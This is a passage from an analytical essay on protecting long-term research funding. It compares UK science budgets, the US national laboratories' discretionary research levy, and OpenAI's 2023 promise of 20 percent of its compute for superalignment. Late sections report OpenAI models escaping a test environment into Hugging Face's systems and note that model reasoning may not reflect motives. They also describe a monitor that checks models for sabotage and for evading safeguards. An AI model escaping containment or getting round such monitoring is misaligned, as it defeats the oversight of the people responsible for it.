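A secure total budget does not guarantee protection for the research within it. The three-year settlement that followed the 2007 raid raised the science budget by 17.5 percent between 2007–08 and 2010–11, but in 2008 the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Fourth Report* found that the government had failed to protect existing and planned research. Ministers had told the research councils to pay 80 percent of the full cost of the research they funded, and to help pay for a new body that promoted technology in industry. The increase did not fully cover these commitments. Large parts of the budget were also tied to joint programmes that mostly followed the government's agenda.

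Physicists had a particular grievance about the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which the government had created in April 2007 by merging two older councils. The committee found that the merger had left one group of researchers with the other's debt, which ministers had promised would not happen. The Royal Society had warned that the new council was not setting aside enough to run its facilities, and that grants to university physics departments would suffer. The total science budget was rising throughout this period, and physicists lost money without any department having to divert funds from it.

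In 2010 Osborne froze the total science budget in cash terms but protected the Medical Research Council's share against inflation. Any increase for the council therefore had to come from other research councils or from the universities. If it was spending £550 million a year, keeping up with price rises of 10.9 percent would cost another £60 million.

The 2026 dispute is about curiosity-driven research, the official category closest to long-horizon work. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides the money into four "buckets", shown here in millions of pounds.

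| Bucket | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| Facilities, skills and other support | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

Curiosity-driven research falls from 40 to 36 percent of the total. With inflation of 2 percent a year, its budget would lose about 6 percent of its purchasing power. These figures may overstate the decline, because UKRI is moving some university funding to other buckets, and universities will still receive it. CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) could not establish how much of the change was a genuine cut. UKRI had said that the budget could not be directly compared with earlier ones, which would have made erosion and relabelling very hard to detect.

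After pressure from CaSE and a parliamentary committee, UKRI produced a rough comparison with the previous year. Based on this comparison, Rathbone (2026, *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons*) accepted that UKRI was protecting curiosity-driven research "on the UKRI definition", but objected to the definition because it includes all the quality-related funding for English universities. That funding makes up 61 percent of the curiosity-driven bucket. Universities can spend it on whatever research they choose, including work for industry, so Rathbone thought one could say at most that the government did not direct it. The science minister replied that dividing the money more finely was not worth the effort.

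Rathbone also criticised the statement that curiosity-driven research makes up more than half of UKRI's investment. In the published allocations it passes half only in 2026–27, and only if one leaves out the fourth bucket. Funding for projects that researchers propose themselves, which best fits the ordinary meaning of "curiosity-driven", rises from £815 million to £866 million, just enough to keep up with inflation of 2 percent. Chapman, in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030*, calls the rising overall budget a vote of confidence in research, but the fastest growth is in UKRI's spending on artificial intelligence as a government priority, which goes from £143 million to £397 million. The separate AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gets a flat £60 million a year.

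Physicists and astronomers have again fared badly. The facilities council's funding for researchers' own proposals is rising from £83 million to £90 million, but *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reported in July that cuts at UKRI had led to the cancellation of several large international projects. By November, physicists were warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities, according to *UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'* (Times Higher Education, 2026). They have an interest in saying so, and some of the projects may have deserved to end. But international instruments take many years to build, and a country that withdraws halfway may lose its investment and its partners' trust.

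Medical research has had similar trouble. In December, Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026) reported that the leaders of three well-known neuroscience programmes were leaving the University of Cambridge after their funder withdrew its core support. Core support funds a whole group, so its members can keep working on a question between project grants. The Medical Research Council's budget for researchers' own proposals stays close to £113 million a year over the same period, so what happened to the three programmes is not visible in the national figures.

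Ministers have set up a separate agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to fund projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. Its budget will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*. Because the agency is separate from UKRI, it does not have to compete with industrial programmes there, and anyone can see in the published accounts if its budget falls. But its money comes from the same department as UKRI's, and the department has said that these figures are also a guide.

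## The discretionary research levy at United States national laboratories

The American national laboratories protect a percentage of their costs for research, whereas Britain's science ring-fence protected a sum that ministers had chosen. The Department of Energy owns 17 of these laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science, and contractors run all but one of them. Under a programme called Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a laboratory's director charges its other programmes a small percentage of their costs and spends the money on new, risky research that the laboratory chooses. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts the total for the year to September 2025 at $1.01 billion, or 4.25 percent of the laboratories' costs, spread over 2,648 projects.

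### How the levy works

If a laboratory charges a 5 percent levy, a programme that does $10 million of work there pays another $500,000, which goes into a pool with the levy from every other programme. Outside customers such as the Defense Department also pay the levy.

Discretionary research funding is almost as old as the national laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission, which first ran them, let directors set aside some money for their scientists' own ideas. In 1977 Congress authorised directors to spend a "reasonable amount" on projects that employees suggested, and a 1990 law capped this spending at 6 percent for laboratories with national security funding.

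Only the three laboratories that mainly do weapons work, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, now have a minimum levy. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires the department to set aside between 5 and 7 percent of the national security money it gives them. A separate law caps the levy at 6 percent for all the laboratories, so in practice the three stay between 5 and 6 percent. In 2025 Livermore charged 5.9 percent and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, charged 0.7 percent. The weapons laboratories spent two thirds of the levy money.

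Scientists propose projects, panels of colleagues and managers rank them, and the laboratory's leaders choose which to fund. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, relevance and impact count for 35 percent of a proposal's score, uniqueness for 30, quality for 20 and team strength for 15. The department checks every project before work starts but rarely rejects one. According to *National Laboratories* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, a project should generally last no more than 36 months. It also may not do a regular programme's work or draw on other money, which stops managers from using the levy to cover overruns.

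The levy gives discretion to the laboratory, and individual scientists get only part of that discretion. Around 2000, Livermore spent 27 percent of its levy on large projects that supported its strategy and 67 percent on smaller exploratory projects that also had to fit the strategy. An open competition for individual scientists' ideas got about 6 percent. At Livermore's 2000 levy rate of 3.3 percent, the competition's share came to 0.2 percent of the laboratory's budget. GAO found that laboratories generally gave the least money to the riskiest work.

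### The cut of fiscal year 2000

In 1999 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the levy for the coming fiscal year. Congress instead lowered the ceiling from 6 to 4 percent and exempted money for cleaning up nuclear waste. Rowberg (2001), in *Department of Energy Research and Development Budget for FY2001*, notes that Congress gave no explicit reason. The House had observed that about $100 million of the levy would come from nuclear weapons programmes, and it probably wanted the department to spend that money on activities Congress had approved.

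GAO's figures, here in millions of dollars, show that the cut fell almost entirely on four laboratories.

| Laboratories | 1999 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | 208.1 | 132.4 | −36% |
| Idaho | 12.5 | 4.8 | −62% |
| Five others | 60.0 | 60.1 | 0% |
| Total | 280.6 | 197.3 | −30% |

The five other laboratories were already charging less than 4 percent, so the new ceiling did not affect them. Idaho was also below 4 percent, but it specialised in environmental work and could no longer charge the levy on its clean-up money.

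If every project lasts three years and costs the same each year, a third of the budget becomes available for new projects each year. After a 36 percent cut in one year, the weapons laboratories would not have had enough to continue all their existing projects in 2000, even if they had started no new ones.

The laboratories said the greatest harm was to recruitment. Universities do not teach nuclear weapons science, so the weapons laboratories attract young scientists with open research and hope that some will later move to weapons work. In January 2000, an advisory board to the energy secretary warned of serious consequences for national security and called even a 6 percent levy "marginally acceptable at best".

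In September 2000 Pete Domenici, a senator from New, Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, told the Senate that recruitment of the best new scientists was at an all-time low. In the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000), he also blamed limits on travel and an investigation at Los Alamos into a hard drive that had turned up behind a machine. He admitted to a "parochial interest". The weapons laboratories probably were losing recruits, but the speech is poor evidence of how many they lost because of the levy.

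For fiscal year 2001, the House wanted to keep the 4 percent ceiling. The Senate voted for 8 percent, which Rowberg thinks was an attempt to end up with 6. The two chambers agreed on 6 percent in the autumn of 2000. In return, the department had to start reporting to Congress each year on how each laboratory spent the money.

### Later changes to the rate

According to Ambrose (2017), in *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review*, Congress raised the levy's ceiling to 8 percent in fiscal year 2006 but made levy projects pay their share of overhead, the shared cost of things like buildings and administration. It intended the two changes to cancel out. In 2014 it lowered the ceiling back to 6 percent but kept the overhead charge.

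If overhead takes a quarter of each dollar, an 8 percent levy funds research worth 6 percent of the laboratory's costs, and a 6 percent levy funds research worth 4.5 percent. The ceiling had returned to its pre-2006 rate of 6 percent, but under this assumption it allowed a quarter less research than it had then.

Congress then became more generous to the weapons laboratories, requiring a minimum levy of 5 percent, its first, from fiscal year 2016. A trial that began in October 2017 stopped these laboratories from spending levy money on general overhead, and Congress made the ban permanent in December 2022. In December 2025 it reenacted the 5 to 7 percent rule in another part of the law (U.S. Code, *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*, 2025).

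Spending has risen quickly along with the laboratories' budgets. It grew from $566 million in 2016 to $734 million in 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports* for 2021, and passed $1 billion in 2025.

### Papers, patents and recruits

In 2017 a panel of the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee reviewed the levy at four laboratories. Its *Subcommittee on LDRD Review Final Report to the Committee* (2017) found that the levy had wholly or partly funded about a quarter of the roughly 1,000 refereed articles Livermore published each year. The levy was less than 6 percent of the laboratory's costs. The articles it funded also appeared in more influential journals and received more citations than Livermore's other articles.

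In fiscal year 2016, the levy made up 4.5 percent of the laboratories' costs and supported 1,034 postdoctoral researchers, 31 percent of all those at the laboratories. At Livermore, between 20 and 40 percent of postdoctoral researchers typically moved into staff jobs.

These comparisons overstate the levy's benefits. Much of Livermore's other money pays for secret weapons work, so open research would produce more articles per dollar even if its ideas were no better. An article counts towards the quarter even if the levy paid for only a small part of it. ASCAC also acknowledged that its citation figures did not allow for differences between scientific fields. The weapons laboratories give new recruits levy projects while they wait for security clearance, so the levy would support many postdoctoral researchers even if none had come because of it.

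Most of the people the levy supports also do other work. According to Exchange Monitor, an audit found that the levy paid for some of the time of 16 percent of the staff at the weapons laboratories in 2015. Only 1,015 of their 28,143 employees, or 3.6 percent, spent at least half their time on work it funded.

The levy's share of patents is unknown. In 2001 GAO found that some laboratories reported five measures of success and others more than a dozen, with no common format, so nobody could add up the results. In 2017 ASCAC found that results were still not tracked consistently. It described individual successes, such as two projects at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on large-scale 3D printing, which led to seven patents and $50 million of further funding from the department.

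The levy's most famous success began at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2008, when the biochemist Jennifer Doudna used its money to study CRISPR, stretches of DNA that help bacteria recognise viruses. In 2012 Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that a bacterial protein called Cas9 could cut DNA at a place the researcher chose. By the end of 2023, British and American regulators had approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that uses this method to edit a patient's cells.

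ASCAC says that the levy project led to the gene-editing technique. But the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose long-term funding Manso and colleagues studied, had supported Doudna since 1997, so the work might have gone ahead without the levy. The laboratories also chose which successes to show the panel. With about 1,700 projects a year, they could have filled a presentation with successes even if the typical project achieved little.

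A fair test would compare scientists who narrowly won levy money with scientists who narrowly missed it. In 2000 the weapons laboratories had a third of their levy cut and five other laboratories lost nothing, but comparing the two groups is not a clean test, because the security investigation at Los Alamos happened in the same year and could also have reduced recruitment there. The existing figures show that the levy pays for a lot of open research and many young scientists, but not how much of this would have happened anyway, or what the programmes would have achieved with the same money.

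### A tax on other people's programmes

The House Appropriations Committee objected in 2000 that the levy created "a completely protected funding category at the expense of all other programs". It wanted the department to request the money separately in each part of its budget, so that Congress could weigh it against other programs. In 2003 the committee called the levy a "tax" and complained that directors could mix defence and civilian money, which Congress keeps apart.

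The committee also distrusted the department's assurances that outside customers approved of the levy. An agency that paid for work at a laboratory had to acknowledge that the levy's research benefited it and was consistent with the laws that funded the agency. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of these customers could reliably certify that the research was consistent with those laws. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

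GAO's *Federal Research* (2004) answered the legal complaint. The department must recover all its costs when it works for another agency, and its contracts with the laboratories make the levy one of those costs. Once the agency has paid, the money belongs to the department, just as a private supplier owns what its customers pay. Officials at six agencies told the auditors that the levy did not stop them from following the law, and none of them could recall an agency refusing to pay. But finance officials at two of the six had never received the department's explanation of the levy. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that customers thought they were getting good value.

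The Department of Energy's main reply is that each kind of customer gets back at least what it pays. In fiscal year 2003, defence customers paid $243 million, and projects likely to benefit defence received $268 million. Other customers paid $113 million, and projects likely to benefit them received $283 million. The two project totals add up to $551 million, although the laboratories spent only $356 million, because a project could count towards both. Basic research often does help both groups, but counting projects twice makes the test very hard to fail. The department used nearly the same test in 2025.

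A levy project at Sandia is a more convincing reply. It created a material that separates radioactive caesium from other waste, and GAO reported that the resulting technology could substantially reduce the cost of cleaning up Hanford, a former plutonium factory. The exemption of 2000 had excused clean-up programmes from paying for this kind of research. Still, one good project does not prove that customers gain on average. With a 5 percent levy, a customer with a fixed budget gets about 95 percent of the work it could otherwise buy.

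### A percentage compared with a fixed sum

Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Air Force, had a similar research programme without a levy. Congress funded the programme directly, at about $25 million a year, according to GAO. The programme's funding would not have grown with Lincoln's other work unless Congress voted for more.

A levy set as a share of a laboratory's budget grows with that budget, without a vote. In fiscal year 2003, nine of the Department of Energy's laboratories spent $347 million of federal levy money, or 4.5 percent of their operating funds. In 2025 the same nine spent $929 million, also 4.5 percent. Had Congress fixed the sum at $347 million, it would have shrunk to 1.7 percent of their operating funds, a much faster erosion than Britain's cash freeze caused. The rules on overhead changed between the two dates, so the research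 share may have changed more than these figures show. The proposed minimum shares of AI companies' compute would also grow automatically, which matters more there because compute is growing much faster than any laboratory's budget.

The levy also protects research from the managers of other programmes, who all pay the same rate at a given laboratory and cannot keep the money by promising quicker results. Congress has less reason to cut a levy than a separate grant, because lowering the rate would let programmes keep more of their money without reducing total spending or the deficit.

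However, if Congress cuts a laboratory's other work by a fifth, the levy also falls by a fifth, while a fixed sum could survive intact. Without a minimum, the size of the levy also depends on the director, as Fermilab's 0.7 percent shows. And because the same ceiling applies to many laboratories, one vote to lower it can reduce the levy at several of them at once, as happened in 2000.

### Three years at a time

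The levy protects the supply of new projects better than it protects any single project. A ten-year question needs at least four consecutive projects, unless a customer takes over the work. If each new proposal has a 50% chance of being funded, a team that has won its first project has a one-in-eight chance of winning the next three.

Some laboratories build long programmes from levy projects. Seven levy projects contributed to Livermore's research on space, and three at Berkeley introduced new mathematical methods before the department gave $10 million to continue the work. But reviewers consider whether a project could grow into a large programme for the department, and Livermore requires every proposal to include an exit plan. Both practices favour research that somebody will want to fund after three years.

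But the limit also frees money for newcomers, and ASCAC points out that a small project can show an idea does not work before the department starts a large programme that would be harder to stop. Laboratories check spending every quarter and progress at least once a year, and they can end a project that keeps missing its goals. Since levy money cannot pay for regular programme work, a manager who ends a project can only give its money to another levy project. This removes the worst reason for cancelling good research, which is to free staff for a product or a customer.

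An AI company that copied the levy for safety research should keep that restriction but change the time limit. Three years might be enough to precisely state a problem in the theory of agency. After that, a weapons laboratory might find a government programme to pay for the next stage, but an AI company would rarely have a customer for such a theory. The company could instead have outside experts decide whether to renew the project, based on what the researchers had learned.

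## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it then had to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise rested on a post on the company's own website, whereas the levy at the American national laboratories rests on a statute. Within a year OpenAI had closed the team it introduced in that post. People familiar with the team's work told a journalist that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, but OpenAI told the United States Senate that it was keeping the promise. The promise was worded so loosely that both statements may be true.

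### A plan that needed chips

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They would jointly lead a new team, Superalignment, and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of making a superintelligent system follow human intent. Developers usually train a model to behave well by having people judge its answers. Sutskever and Leike expected this to stop working once models could do things that people cannot reliably judge.

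The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and then run it on a very large scale. They would first need a way to train such a system, with other AI systems helping people evaluate its work. They would then automatically search the trained system for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

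All of this takes a lot of compute, so a compute guarantee suited the team better than it would have suited researchers developing theories of agency. Sutskever and Leike called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and advertised for machine learning engineers. The team's goal was years away, but many of its experiments could produce results within months.

### What the wording left open

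In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The words "to date" based the promise on the company's capacity at that time, so later growth would not increase it. But "secured" could mean only the chips that OpenAI could already use, or also chips it had contracted to receive later. If the contracted chips provided as much compute as the existing ones, counting them would double the promise.

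It was also unclear what period the 20 percent covered. OpenAI might have meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, reported that even the team did not know. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The source thought the promise could mean 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

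The announcement also left unclear who would get the compute. Near the top, OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 percent in a single sentence, and most readers assumed the compute was for the team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, including some that would prepare the new methods for use in products.

### How much the readings differ

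How much compute OpenAI promised depends heavily on the period and the total to which the 20 percent applies. This example uses an invented growth rate, and one unit is the work that OpenAI's 2023 chips can do in a year. If the company's compute triples every year, it has 1 unit in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, or 40 altogether. The table gives the protected compute as a percentage of the company's total in each year, and in units over the whole period.

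| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each year's current total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8.0 |
| 20 percent of 2023 capacity every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| 5 percent of 2023 capacity every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 1 percent of 2023 capacity for three years, then 17 percent | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2 |

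OpenAI promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date". This rules out the first row, which shows what someone would expect after hearing that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute. The least demanding readings require only a fortieth as much compute as that row, or a fifteenth if OpenAI's compute only doubled every year.

OpenAI's compute has grown so fast that a share outsiders would call tiny could satisfy some readings of the promise. If OpenAI gave this research 1 percent of each year's compute, it would use 0.4 units over the four years, twice what the least demanding readings require. At 2 percent it would use 0.8 units, the same total as a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year, although most of the compute would come in the last year.

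Because OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 capacity, that compute would become a smaller share of the company's total as the total grew. Inflation alone cut the purchasing power of Britain's frozen science budget by about a tenth in four years. In this example, the promised compute's share of the total falls by 96 percent by the fourth year, even if OpenAI hands over every chip on time.

Delivering the compute late would have made some sense, because the team planned to develop an automated researcher first and then use vast amounts of compute to run it. But in the last row of the table, the large final delivery is only 0.6 percent of the company's compute that year. OpenAI would have to go far beyond its 2023 promise to give an automated researcher vast resources in 2027.

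### What the team received

Six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. They said the team received far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between these reviews, which OpenAI called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total use never came near 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

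A four-year promise has to be upheld at 15 quarterly reviews to last into its final quarter. With a 95 percent chance at each review, it would have only a 46 percent chance of being upheld at all 15. OpenAI does not seem to have upheld its promise to the team at the first review.

Leike supported part of this account under his own name. In posts on X after he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The posts that Kahn quotes do not mention the 20 percent, so they confirm a shortage of compute but not its size.

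The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share had been between 1 and 2 percent, mostly on old chips. OpenAI disputes this. If the report is right, the age of the chips matters as well as their number. If 2 percent of a company's chips work half as fast as the average, they supply only about 1 percent of its computing, and researchers may be unable to use them for experiments on the newest models. A promise stated in compute "secured to date" makes this outcome more likely, because a company can meet it with hardware that its other teams no longer want.

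Agreement among six people is fairly good evidence about a team that had about 25 members when it closed. But they may have formed their view together, and researchers who have just lost an argument over chips are not neutral judges of it. Kahn's report also omits the number and size of the team's requests and the quality of the proposed experiments. One source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which is a direct sign that the team lacked chips rather than ideas. Nobody has yet shown the same for the theory of agency.

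The sources had reasons to stay anonymous. Some still worked at OpenAI and feared losing their jobs. People who left had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, or they could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. But for the promise's first ten months, the people best placed to say that OpenAI was not keeping it risked losing a great deal of money if they spoke.

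### The loss of Sutskever

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to Kahn, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute, and five sources said its difficulties grew worse after the dismissal.

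Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The two accounts are compatible, since a shortage can get worse. But if that source is right, the team was short of compute even when one of its leaders was chief scientist and sat on the board. Charles Stine, by contrast, sat on the committee that controlled DuPont's research money.

OpenAI had not given the Superalignment team a contract or a separate stock of chips, and nobody outside the company had the right to inspect its allocations. The executives who decided on the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research and technology, so any chip they gave to Superalignment was unavailable to their other groups. They could refuse a request without announcing, or perhaps even believing, that they had abandoned the promise.

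Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman about reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its promise to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not.

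The senators had left out the words that limited the promise to the compute of July 2023, and so asked about a much larger commitment than OpenAI had made. They had also asked for the real percentage only if the answer was no, and OpenAI answered yes. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the reply came from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. OpenAI told the senators that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over several years, and was still upholding that commitment. It also said it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Its answer about the commitment gave no figure for the compute it had used.

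Altman said much the same in public on 1 August, writing in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. This time Altman left out the date. Taken literally, his post promised a fifth of the company's current compute, which in the invented example would be three times as much in the second year as in the first. Kwon's reply, made within days of the post, used the old total, so the two statements promised different amounts.

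OpenAI was right that it had not reserved the compute for one team, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI separated from its other safety work in the same announcement. It described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance on AI. If the promise covers all safety work, that existing work counts towards it.

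The 2024 wording relabelled existing work as part of the promise. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a fraudster is safety work, but OpenAI would have had to build one anyway, and it counts towards the promise only under the 2024 wording. The change made the promise much easier to keep without reallocating any compute.

It is therefore less clear than Kahn's sources suggest that OpenAI has broken the promise. The Superalignment team clearly did not get a fifth of the 2023 capacity in its first year. But other teams may have used some compute on the same problem, and OpenAI could still deliver most of the total near the end of the four years. That period ends in July 2027, seven months after December 2026. Someone with the company's records could probably settle whether it had met the least demanding reading of the promise. The senators could not test Kwon's answer without those records,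 and a letter gave them no power to demand more.

### What the team published

In December 2023, five months after the announcement, the team published experiments on how a weaker AI model might supervise a stronger one. People supervising a superintelligent system would be in the weaker model's position. Nobody can yet test how well people would do this, so the researchers used two existing models instead. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, labeled a set of examples. The researchers then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes.

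GPT-4 did better than its teacher, GPT-2, rather than simply learning to copy its mistakes, though it usually did worse than it would have with correct labels. The result gave some reason to hope that people could get good behaviour from a system they only partly understand. But GPT-2's mistakes may be unlike people's, and a superintelligent system might have a motive to mislead its supervisors, which GPT-4 did not have in this test.

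It was a useful result for a small team in its first half-year, and it shows how quickly some work on a distant problem can produce evidence. It also shows that the team could do some work without the promised compute. The team had enough compute for this experiment, but any experiments it lacked the chips to run could not appear among its published papers. The result is therefore weak evidence for a supporter of OpenAI's managers who argues that the team did not need 20 percent.

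### Altman and Brockman's case

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism in May 2024. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep improving as models did but, as Kahn describes it, they wanted more testing of the models then in development and less theory about how to make later ones safe. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and thought they would learn how to proceed by observing real systems.

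A good argument for working with current models is that researchers find out within days whether a method fails, and they can see problems that nobody predicted. Researchers who study systems that do not exist have to guess what will go wrong, and they may guess badly. Two observations from the summer of 2026 support this argument, and theoretical work on agency would not have produced either. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

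However, this argument does not apply to the Superalignment team, which did run experiments and got its best-known result from models that OpenAI already had. The disagreement was about which systems the experiments should prepare for. No release depends on knowing how people could supervise a system they do not understand, so managers can always postpone that question. If OpenAI judges all its safety researchers by what they contribute to the next model, managers will keep postponing it without anybody deciding to drop it.

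Two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training because its safeguards had fallen behind its models, which gave it some reason to regret the wait. Its new safeguards depend partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's motives. The Superalignment team had planned to work on finding out what a model is really trying to do. No one knows whether the team would have succeeded with two more years and a fifth of the 2023 compute.

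### The long-term teams after May 2024

OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, another group concerned with the more distant future, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described this in court in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, managers told Campbell at the end of 2024 that they would dissolve the team and the Superalignment team as well. They offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would allow the same kind of work, and left.

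In this testimony, Campbell dated the end of Superalignment about half a year later than Kahn did. Kahn's date is more reliable because he reported the closure the week it happened, while Campbell was recalling it later. Campbell also said that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products over the years, and that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, but called this a "speculative opinion", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

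*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever also testified, and said Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He had led that team and later founded a competing laboratory, so his view is hardly disinterested. Still, his ranking is notable because he had been the company's chief scientist, and its managers had plainly ranked the work lower when they allocated chips.

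KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with Altman. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit organisation, so the verdict has no bearing on the promise of compute. The testimony of Campbell and Sutskever helps explain what happened to the teams and what their members thought of the work, but it does not establish how many chips Superalignment had.

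OpenAI continued doing safety research after it closed these teams. It publishes evaluations of its models and a framework for managing their most serious risks, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness. But the company declined to comment when TechCrunch asked about its current approach to aligning AI as capable as people. In August 2026, The Next Web, citing the news site Axios, reported that several senior alignment researchers had left OpenAI, along with its head of ethics.

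That same month OpenAI said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research". Its examples were mostly about models already in training. It was improving the systems that score a model's behaviour, training models to be more honest about what they had done, and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in their tests. This work is useful, and some of it may apply to much stronger systems. It is also the kind of research that Altman and Brockman had asked for in 2024. OpenAI did not say what share of its compute went to this research, whereas Anthropic has at least estimated the safety share of its research compute for one week. OpenAI also did not mention a team working on superintelligence.

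### The other 20 percent

OpenAI made that statement on 18 August 2026. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also described a new system for monitoring the company's own models during training and testing, and estimated that the system would use compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent promised in 2023, and OpenAI did not connect the two, but they are easy to confuse.

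The monitoring starts with small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

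OpenAI requires this for all testing and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires this for any use of tools by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks.

The percentage therefore applies only to the monitored work. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its compute, the overhead would be 2 percent of the total, and if it monitored half, the overhead would be 10 percent. The Next Web pointed out that the company has not said what proportion it monitors. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the overhead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) accurately described the overhead as an extra burden on "aspects of training", but a hurried reader could take this to mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute now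 goes to safety.

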